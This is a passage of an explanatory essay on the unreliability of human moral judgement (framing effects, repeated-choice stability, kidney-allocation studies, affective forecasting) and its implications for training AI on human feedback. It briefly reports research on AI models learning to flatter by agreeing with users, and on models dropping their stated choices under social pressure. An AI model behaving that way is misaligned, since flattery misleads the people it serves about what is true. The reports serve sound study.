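# Whether human moral judgement is systematically unreliable, and what follows for building AI on human values

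## What it would mean for moral judgement to be unreliable

Moral judgement means forming beliefs about what is right or wrong, good or bad. Psychologists study how people form these beliefs, and philosophers argue over when to trust them. The subject also matters in practice because companies train AI systems on ordinary people's ratings of what is helpful or harmful.

One such set of ratings contains a plain example of a mistaken judgement. An annotator, a person paid to rate text, scored requests to a chatbot for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report the pair and treat the two requests as equivalent.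 We can see the mistake without a theory of ethics, because at least one of the scores doesn't reflect what the annotator thinks about sabotaging reactors, whatever that is.

Across 281 comparisons of requests with the same meaning, 71 per cent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. So people are neither random nor dependable on this task. How far anyone should build an AI system on people's judgements about value depends partly on how often those judgements are wrong and whether the errors lean in some direction.

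### Judgement, preference and welfare

Moral cognition means the mental processes by which people judge what is right or wrong, good or bad. A value judgement is any judgement that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth having, for oneself or for others. This includes judgements that are not about morality, such as "she would be happier in another job".

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Stated preferences are what people say they want or value, and revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. When a smoker says he wants to quit and then buys another packet, his stated preference conflicts with his revealed one.

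Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, and some versions count only what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Objective list theories hold that goods such as friendship or knowledge may benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

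Whether a choice is a mistake depends on the theory of well-being. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a young man has trained as a monk since early childhood, and someone offers him work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he stays. On the simplest desire theory, he has made no error, because he gets what he wants. If the test is what he would want with full information, he may have chosen badly. A hedonist would need to know how he would feel as a gardener.

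Economists mostly sided with the desire theorists, because pleasure is hard to observe and harder to compare between people. They began to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences revealed by choices, which made it measurable. This also nearly ruled out mistaken choices by definition, since a person who chooses what is worse for her is counted as preferring it.

### Noise and bias

A process of judgement is reliable if a high proportion of its judgements are correct. Psychologists also speak of "test-retest reliability", which means only that people give the same answer when asked again. Answers can be consistent in this sense and still be wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much.

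Errors come in two kinds, bias and noise. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the error. His co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of guessing how long a new kitchen will take. Nearly everyone guesses too low, which is bias, and no two people guess the same, which is noise.

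The difference between a shared lean and random scatter matters because averaging removes only the scatter. Suppose 1,000 independent raters score something on a 100-point scale and a correct score exists. Each rater's error is *b* + *s*, where *b* is a lean that all raters share and *s* is personal scatter with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The scatter in the average of *N* raters has a standard deviation of 10/√*N*, or about 0.3 points for 1,000 raters, so with no shared lean the average is very accurate. If everyone leans 5 points too high, the average is also about 5 points too high, and more raters do not help. The expected squared error of the average is *b*² + 100/*N*, which for a 5-point lean is 125 with one rater, 25.1 with a thousand and 25.0001 with a million.

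Averaging helps much less if the raters' scatter is not independent. With a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they all read the same instructions, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below about 3.2 points, however many people take part.

Disagreement is also not always noise, which Sibony defines as "unwanted variability". In his example, two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, so at least one of them must be wrong. But two people who disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a kind one may simply value different things.

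### Testing without an answer key

That arithmetic assumed a correct score, and in ethics there is no agreed list of correct scores. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this position in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with someone looking at the back of a shooting target, who sees the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. She can tell whether the shots are scattered, but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

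Some bias can be detected without knowing the right answer. If a change that should make no difference shifts people's judgements as a group, then their judgements are biased in at least one of the two conditions, though the shift doesn't show which. Much of the evidence of bias in moral judgement has this form.

The claim that a factor should make no difference to a judgement is itself a moral claim. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the experiments, calls a judgement unreliable when it tracks factors that the judge would on reflection reject as morally irrelevant, and it grants that calling a factor irrelevant is part of a moral theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* likewise grants that science can show that something sways people's judgements, but that it takes a further moral judgement to say that the influence distorts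 them. Few people would dispute that the tidiness of the judge's desk is morally irrelevant, but it is more open to dispute whether, for instance, it should matter that the victim is a relative rather than a stranger.

Researchers have several indirect tests to use in place of the missing key, and each rests on an assumption of its own.

The simplest test of reliability is whether judgements stay the same when nothing relevant changes. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people made their usual choice about 99 per cent of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time in controversial ones. Someone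 tossing a coin would have scored about 59 per cent, so even the hard cases drew fairly steady answers. The test also assumes that nothing relevant changed in the person. A participant who changed her mind after further thought has made no error, and one who finds two patients almost equally deserving may switch without making a serious error.

This test does not assume that moral truths exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who reject moral facts can still hold that a rational person aims at consistency and would want to know where she falls short. But the test cannot show that a judgement is correct, because a consistently held prejudice passes it. A consistent misunderstanding passes too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent while measuring something other than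 what the task's designers intended.

A second approach, used in research on affective forecasting, compares people's predictions of their feelings with their later experience. Researchers ask people how they will feel after a move or a break-up, then ask them afterwards how they do feel, and treat the later report as the correct answer. This assumes that people report their present feelings accurately and use the scale the same way both times. It also assumes that feelings are a large part of welfare. A woman who wrongly expected to enjoy medicine may still have chosen well, if what counts is the work she did.

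The obvious way to check a judgement about someone else's life is to compare it with that person's own report, as when a doctor and a patient each rate how good the patient's life is. The comparison assumes that the patient knows best, which is plausible for pain but less so for everything else, since people can grow used to bad circumstances and call themselves content. An objective list theorist would not treat such a report as decisive.

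People's beliefs about themselves can be checked against their behaviour. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before asking them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice the switch. This comparison assumes that the test covered the opinions they had in mind, but a person may have firm convictions about her family and none about e-mail surveillance. Ratings of individual statements were more informative, since people were more likely to notice a reversal the further their original answer was from the middle of the scale.

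The remaining test is whether a belief came from a process that tracks the truth. Someone who learned that a chemical in the water supply had affected all her moral judgements would have some reason to doubt them, even if she could not identify a particular error. Arguments of this kind, called debunking arguments, rest on the assumptions that there is a truth to track and that the critic can tell good origins from bad without relying on judgements whose own origins are just as doubtful.

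### How human judgements enter an AI system

A large language model first learns to continue text from a vast body of writing, which leaves it able to produce many kinds of answer, good and bad. To steer it, developers show people a question with two answers and ask which is better. They use thousands of these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people chose tend to score higher. Then they adjust the language model so that its own answers score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a chain of aggregation that collapses conflicting individual judgements into one collective preference. Developers also train on written principles, evaluations by other AI systems and tasks with checkable answers, but people's judgements still help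 determine what counts as acceptable.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the comparisons mean what developers need them to mean only if the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many annotators recovers the signal. They accept that these conditions roughly hold where one answer is clearly better. They doubt that the conditions hold for questions of value, where people may make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one.

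*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that people can be only weakly committed to these choices. Fifty participants did a standard comparison task, and on one trial in five, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They caught 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. Missing a swap does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary, and online workers have little reason to stop and object. But the choices also varied between people. Participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

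### The argument

Put in premises, the case against taking such judgements literally runs as follows.

1. People's value judgements respond to things that do not bear on value.
2. The resulting errors are systematic. They lean the same way across people or occasions, so averaging does not cancel them.
3. An AI system built on those judgements inherits the errors or enlarges them.
4. So developers should not take the judgements at face value as a specification of what the system is to do.

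A few cases like the reactor ratings are enough to establish a weak form of the opening premise. How much the premise matters depends on how many judgements it covers, and some famous examples have not held up. The review of the experiments found reasonable support for the claim that the order in which people read cases affects their judgements. It found no good reason to believe that disgust and cleanliness have a real effect, and it reported failed replications and strong signs of selective publication in that research.

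The most important claim is that errors lean one way, which is also the hardest to show without knowing the correct answers. The best evidence from AI training data is a pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues found in the harm ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Random errors that cancel out would not produce this pattern. But it may partly reflect the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so high ratings and consistency would go together even if no one's judgement were better than anyone else's.

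A reward model inherits raters' errors simply by fitting its data well, but those errors grow only when a system searches for whatever raters overvalue. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give flattery as an example. People say they want an accurate and honest assistant but reward the one that agrees with them, so a model trained for approval learns to agree.

Kazeev and Phan go further than the premises above. They hold that aggregated preferences are the wrong target altogether, and that developers should train for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This conclusion needs an extra premise, that people can check those qualities against something other than human approval. Under the basic argument, human judgements still count as evidence, and developers need only allow for error when interpreting them.

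Human moral judgement could be unreliable even if no better judge exists. In a few studies, people with doctorates in moral philosophy made mistakes much like everyone else's, though the interpretation of those results is disputed. AI judges have problems too. When Wu put fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 under explicit social pressure, the typical model abandoned its own stated choice about 91 per cent of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a way to correct people's answers for them, but warns of paternalism, because whoever decides that a person's true preference differs from the one she expressed has made a value judgement on her behalf.

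## Moral judgements that change when nothing relevant has changed

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of how a case is presented, such as its wording or its order among other cases. In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued from such effects that people should not rely on their moral intuitions without further support. He uses "intuition" to mean a moral belief that a person has not inferred from other beliefs, such as the immediate conviction that it would be wrong to push a stranger off a bridge.

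Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which in slightly simpler words is this.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know it, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
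3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer can give no argument for them. He accepts that someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise may be justified, but only if she could give a reason for her belief.

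The second premise doesn't depend on knowing which verdicts are correct, because two conflicting verdicts on the same act cannot both be right. But a process such as eyesight can make some mistakes and still be reliable. Demaree-Cotton therefore amends the premise to say that intuitions are unreliable only if a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them. The third premise then has to become a claim about how likely this is. Sinnott-Armstrong names no exact cut-off, though he treats a 45 per cent chance of error as clearly too high.

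### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing effect in 1981. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reprints the wording. The United States is preparing for a disease that scientists expect to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One group reads that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under Programme C, while Programme D carries a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

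Programmes A and C have the same outcome, since saving 200 out of 600 leaves 400 dead, and B and D are the same gamble. On average 200 people survive under any of the four, so a person could reasonably prefer either the sure option or the gamble. But she has no obvious reason to switch between them depending on whether she reads about lives saved or deaths. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

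Asking more people would not have helped, because averaging does not remove the bias when everyone answers under the same frame. A poll of a million people would have found a large majority for the sure programme with the first wording and a large majority against it with the second.

We cannot tell from the two percentages how many individuals would have answered differently under the other wording, because each person saw only one version. If the two groups differed only in the wording they saw, 72 per cent of people would choose the sure option in the first version and 22 per cent in the second. Several mixtures of people would produce those totals, and the table gives the two extremes.

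| How a person would answer | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| Sure option for lives saved, gamble for deaths | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble for lives saved, sure option for deaths | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| **Would change with the wording** | **50%** | **94%** |

If *x* per cent would choose the sure option both times, the share who change is (72 − *x*) + (22 − *x*), or 94 − 2*x*. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 22, that share lies between 50 and 94 per cent. It is 50 per cent only if everyone who changes does so in the same direction.

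Some critics deny that the two versions are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version, and people who change their answer are responding sensibly to what they were told. McDonald and colleagues reply that this objection would need checking case by case and does not affect the measured size of the effect. If the objection holds, though, less of the effect counts as error.

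### How large framing effects are

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral choice in positive terms, such as lives saved, and in negative terms, such as lives lost. In the experiments that gave different people different versions, the average effect was *d* = 0.50.

The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread within a group. If people rate an act on a 100-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20, a *d* of 0.50 means the wording moves the average by 10 points. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion would otherwise split evenly, a *d* of 0.50 corresponds roughly to 60 per cent saying yes under one wording and 40 per cent under the other. The original disease result corresponds to a *d* of more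 than 1, at least twice the average of 0.55 that McDonald and colleagues found across experiments with the same problem.

The published average is probably too high. Small studies with small effects were largely missing from the literature, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. We would expect this if journals rejected weaker results or researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. McDonald and colleagues used a standard correction that adds hypothetical missing studies until the large and small effects balance. It added 93 studies and cut the average to 0.22, which means about 54 per cent against 46 on the evenly split question. The effect remained after this correction, but 0.22 is itself uncertain because the correction assumes that unpublished studies explain the imbalance.

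The average also comes from a narrow range of cases. About 85 per cent of the estimates came from the disease problem or a variant of it, such as one with a different catastrophe or number of lives. The remaining studies are too few to settle how far wording affects judgements about lying, stealing or loyalty. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), an early study of several moral dilemmas, found that the effects of wording and order were not always large and did not always appear.

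### How many intuitions are stable

Demaree-Cotton finds the evidence mostly reassuring. She leaves out the disease problem because participants choose a programme rather than judge whether an act is right or wrong. For the remaining studies, she takes the difference between the percentages of people who held a view under each frame and treats it as the chance that the frame decided a given person's answer.

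In one of Demaree-Cotton's examples, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the used car he is selling her. When participants first read a version in which the two are strangers, and later one in which they are friends, 88 per cent rated the lie to a friend as worse. When they read the versions in the opposite order, 66 per cent did. The difference is 22 points, so she puts the chance that a person's answer would have stayed the same if the order had been reversed at 78 per cent. Across thirty statistically significant effects, mostly of order, her average is 80 per cent, with a range from 60 to 96. She thinks 80 per cent is high enough to justify a belief at least provisionally, and well above the 55 per cent that Sinnott-Armstrong rejects.

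Demaree-Cotton also expects everyday moral beliefs to be more reliable than the verdicts in these experiments, which mostly use strange dilemmas in which it is hard to see what is right. Even among these dilemmas, order changes some verdicts much more than others. In the Switch case, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley. In one study she cites, 94 per cent of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley if they read Switch first, but 78 per cent if they read Footbridge first. Their verdicts on pushing the man hardly changed, at 46 and 48 per cent. Nobody has reported a wording that makes people approve of torturing a child, and outside ethics, framing effects also shrink when people hold strong attitudes.

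McDonald and colleagues object to the subtraction. A 20-point difference between two groups does not mean that a randomly chosen person has a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, as the disease problem shows. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is a best case. She assumes that a frame never shifts anyone's answer in the opposite direction, so her method gives the smallest share of people who could have changed. In the used-car story, the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent.

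The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data themselves. On an evenly split question, a *d* of 0.50 is a gap of about 20 percentage points, which is Demaree-Cotton's average, and the corrected *d* of 0.22 is a gap of about 9. McDonald and colleagues argue that moral judgements are less reliable than she suggests, but by their corrected figure the judgements would be about 91 per cent reliable at best.

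Counting changed verdicts also misses changes in the strength of a judgement. Someone who finds an act appalling under one wording and slightly wrong under another has given the same verdict twice, so Demaree-Cotton's method counts her as stable. But strength matters when intuitions conflict. A philosopher may give up a theory that clashes with a strong intuition but keep it if the intuition is weak, so a wording that only weakens the intuition could change her conclusion.

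Real situations may also contain several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20 per cent chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry and replies that nobody had studied how frames combine. She also grants that an average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone is vulnerable some of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all of the time.

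To find out which people change their answers, researchers have to show the same person both versions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this with four types of moral framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This design can understate the influence of framing, because people who notice that two questions are the same may answer consistently for appearance's sake. It can also exaggerate that influence if people sometimes change their answers to an identical question. To separate those changes from framing effects, a study would need to repeat the same wording as well as change it.

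### Whether philosophers do better

Many philosophers use intuitions about imagined cases as evidence for or against moral theories. Some of them have replied to the framing studies that the participants had no philosophical training. Physicists do not worry about what untrained people find intuitive in physics, so perhaps ethicists can ignore untrained people's reactions to trolley cases. Psychologists can test this reply, which is called the expertise defence.

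For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged a pair of trolley cases in random order, then two cases modelled on the disease problem. The researchers chose famous cases so that philosophers would recognise them and have a good chance of avoiding the effect. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

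Wording and order substantially affected the philosophers' judgements, at least as much as they affected those of the other academics, and the instructions to reflect did not reduce these effects. Philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects, had a settled opinion on the cases or had expertise in them were no less affected.

In an earlier study, from 2012, the same researchers found that the order of cases could also influence philosophers' views on a general principle. The principle was that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after one order of cases and 46 per cent after the other. This complicates the advice to check intuitions by reasoning, because the cases a person happened to read first may have influenced the principle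 she reasons from. But the same study found no such effect among philosophers for a principle about acts and omissions.

Philosophers did slightly better in a later experiment. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one case, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others read an ending about the fisherman being killed. The change in wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. By a strict statistical test, the only other significant effect was in the case modelled on the disease problem, where both groups were affected. By a looser test, philosophers were biased in three cases and laypeople in four.

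This difference is weak evidence that philosophers have an advantage. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ, and across all five cases the gap between philosophers and laypeople was not significant. Wiegmann also acknowledged, in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Even if philosophers have an advantage on some cases, Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell by reflection alone which cases those are.

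A different objection, raised by a reader of their article, is that acts people describe as killings usually are worse than acts they describe as rescues, so the word "killed" is normally a useful clue. Wiegmann agreed that reacting to it might be a good rule of thumb that fails in a case like Carl's. If so, laboratory cases would overstate how often moral judgements are wrong in ordinary life, where descriptions tend to match the facts.

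Ethics may also be a poor field for acquiring this kind of skill. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, compares it with chess, where players practise on thousands of positions and soon find out whether they judged them correctly. Moral philosophers get no such feedback, because no one has the correct answers. Horvath concludes that the special reliability of philosophers' intuitions is largely a myth. But he thinks philosophers can give a better reply, which is that in good philosophical work they argue for their verdicts on cases and don't simply report them. If they do, the intuitions tested in the experiments matter less to ethics than its critics suppose.

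### Influences that did not hold up

Researchers have reported that moral judgements are altered by things unrelated to the case being judged, such as a bad smell, a feeling of disgust or the presence of cleaning products. The review of the experiments already mentioned found little remaining support for these results. McDonald and colleagues also cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which found the effect to be weaker than many moral psychologists claim.

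Two findings about philosophers are also in doubt. One team reported that the smell of a disinfectant affected philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. Horvath considers this finding highly questionable because similar experiments have generally failed to replicate. The same team reported that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether a case was about "you" or someone called Jim. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this in their large experiment and found no significant effect in either group.

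Effects of wording and order on moral judgement have held up much better than effects of smell. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that researchers once took both smell and framing effects as evidence that barely noticeable influences sway people's judgements. Now that the smell evidence is gone, the post argues, framing effects need an explanation that does not depend on people being so easily swayed.

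Wording may change people's moral judgements because they have several stable intuitions that conflict. Someone may firmly believe that it is good to save lives and also that nobody should choose who dies. The word "saved" brings the first belief to mind and the word "die" the second. On this view the frame draws on beliefs the person already holds, and they would respond the same way to the same frame next year. This would explain why wording tends to move people in a predictable direction, and why it matters most in dilemmas, where there are strong considerations on both sides.

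The explanation makes people look less erratic. But if two descriptions really are equivalent, a person who approves under one and disapproves under the other is still wrong at least once, however stable the beliefs behind her answers. The explanation does suggest a remedy, which is to show her both descriptions and let her decide which belief to revise.

### The same question a week later

If people had stable intuitions and nothing else affected their answers, they would give the same verdict each time they read the same case in the same words. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested this with 288 participants and six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should kill the one person. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names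 changed.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's first ratings perfectly predicted their second, and 0 that they were no help in predicting them. The result was slightly below the 0.70 that psychologists often regard as adequate for a questionnaire, but within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 found for earlier questionnaires about morality.

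Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted how many verdicts changed, which a correlation does not show. In 14 per cent of cases, a person switched from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8 per cent, for a surgeon who could kill one patient to obtain organs for five, to 20 per cent, for a case about diverting poisonous gas. The reversals were seldom small steps across the middle of the scale, and averaged 3.56 points out of a possible six. They came from many participants rather than a few erratic ones. Although 46 per cent never reversed a verdict, a third did so once and most of the others did so twice.

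Framing experiments that compare groups cannot detect this kind of instability, because the percentages stay the same if as many people switch from "should" to "should not" as switch the other way. So even if Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80 per cent were right about framing, it would not be the chance that a person gives the same answer on another day.

A considered change of mind is not an error, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round and looked for signs of reasoned change among the 241 who completed it and passed an attention check. They expected reasoned changes to last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only about 19 per cent of the reversals came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma. People who scored higher on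 a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse a verdict.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that most of the changes did not result from reflection. A person who is still making up her mind may go back and forth for good reasons, and people do not always know why they changed an answer. Some participants may also not have taken imaginary sharks and gas leaks seriously, in which case the questionnaire, rather than their moral views, would explain part of the instability.

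Whether 14 per cent is a lot depends on what the judgements are used for. Researchers sometimes use a person's answer to a single dilemma to classify her as a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their overall consequences. With this method, about one in seven people would get a different label a week later. Averaging over several dilemmas reduces the problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that people rightly expect more reliability from an aeroplane than from a skateboard, and that moral judgements about life and death call for reliability closer to the aeroplane's.

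### Who should get the kidney

Decisions about organ transplants are a more realistic test, and researchers have proposed building AI systems that follow people's views on them. In the small study by Boerstler and colleagues, described above, people almost always repeated their answer when one patient had a clearly stronger claim, but less often when the claims were close. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeats the test on a larger scale and reports results from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two imaginary patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life they stood to gain, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

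Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, twice each time. For each of these, Keswani and colleagues found the patient whom a participant chose most often and calculated

response stability = (number of times she chose that patient) ÷ (number of times she saw the comparison).

Someone who saw the same comparison ten times and chose Patient A eight times has a stability of 80 per cent. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison.

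These figures are not on the same scale as the 14 per cent in the trolley study, which compared one answer with one other answer. If a person gives her usual answer with probability *p* each time, independently, two of her answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 11 per cent when *p* = 0.94 and 32 per cent when *p* = 0.80, so the most difficult kidney comparisons may have been less stable than the trolley cases. Stability scores also have to be compared with chance, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 66 per cent after six presentations and 62 per cent after ten.

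The study may underestimate how inconsistent people are, because more than a thousand people started but did not complete three valid sessions, and those who stayed were probably more careful than average. But the participants were laypeople choosing between imaginary patients, and a transplant doctor might be more consistent.

Stability depended strongly on how hard the comparison was. In the easiest comparisons, seven of the eight features favoured one patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Keswani and colleagues also measured difficulty separately for each participant. They used her answers to the other comparisons to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then scored both patients by adding up their weighted features. A smaller gap between the two scores should mean a harder choice for her.

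In the statistical model behind this method, choices are less stable when the two patients' scores are close. The probability of choosing Patient A is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*g*), where *g* is A's score minus B's. If the gap is 3, she chooses A about 95 per cent of the time. If it is 0.2, she chooses A only 55 per cent of the time, because a slight change in how she weighs one feature can reverse the result. In both kidney studies, people's choices were less stable when the gap was smaller, as the model predicts.

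Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In all three of the controversial comparisons in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. In one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 on their usual ones. They could also go back and correct each choice, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

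Boerstler and colleagues accept that some people switch because they are indifferent between the two patients, but note that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney. Close calls also matter a great deal to anyone who wants to learn a person's values from her choices. In easy cases, almost any set of weights gives the same answer, so her choices reveal little about how she would trade years of life against time on the waiting list. Hard cases are more informative, but her answers to them are the least steady.

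### A change of mind or noise

Both groups of researchers also tested whether people's way of deciding changed between sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. But much of the disagreement came from the method. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed the same rules, the predictions of models fitted to different sessions still matched only 89 per cent of the time.

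Keswani and colleagues found that about half of the participants gave fairly stable answers and tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values, or they may have got tired and started ignoring information, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. Another 153 people gave unstable answers and seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave each feature throughout the study. Some of them may have been considering each case afresh, and others may have been answering more or less at random.

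Developers who train a system on such choices need to know why a person's answers changed, because giving more weight to recent answers makes sense after a change of mind but not after a lapse of attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell this from choices alone, even when they collect them over several sessions, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Those reasons can mislead too. In the park survey, people explained opinions that researchers had secretly reversed as if they were their own.

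## Whether people know what is good for them

A person's prediction of her own feelings, which psychologists call an affective forecast, is easier to check than a moral judgement, because she can later report how she feels. When she judges which of two patients should get a kidney, nothing that happens later shows whether she judged correctly.

People often make choices based on how they expect to feel, as when someone turns down a job abroad because she expects to be lonely. If most people's expectations are wrong in the same direction, many will pursue things that disappoint them or avoid things that would have done them no harm, and a survey of what they want will contain the same error.

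The best-known claim in this field is that people tend to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect their feelings. This tendency is called the impact bias.

### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their predictions averaged 3.89. The 36 students who had broken up with someone in the previous two months reported an average of 5.42, no lower than the current happiness of students who had never been through a break-up.

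The researchers then asked academics how happy they would be if they did or didn't get tenure, a permanent post, and compared their predictions with the happiness of former colleagues who had already received a decision. They also asked voters leaving a polling station how they would feel a month after their candidate for governor won or lost, and phoned them a month later to ask how they felt.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
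|---|---|---|
| New relationship, about six months in | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Break-up, two months later | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure refused, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Candidate won, a month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Candidate lost, a month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |

People were clearly too pessimistic about how they would feel after bad events, but across the three studies they were barely too optimistic about good ones. The academics' predictions for the later years after a refusal were accurate, so they knew they would get over it eventually, but they misjudged how soon.

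None of these comparisons is strong evidence alone. The students who predicted how they would feel after a break-up were different people from those who reported how they felt, and those who had never had a break-up may have been the ones who would take it hardest. The students making predictions may also have imagined being left, while some of those reporting had done the leaving. The tenure study avoids this last problem, because nobody wants to be refused tenure, but only seven of the academics who replied had been refused it in the previous five years. The election study followed the same voters, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57.

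### Why people would exaggerate

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes, and later research has focused mostly on two of them. One is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. For example, a woman who imagines losing her job leaves out her friends, her garden and the leaking roof that will soon take up most of her attention.
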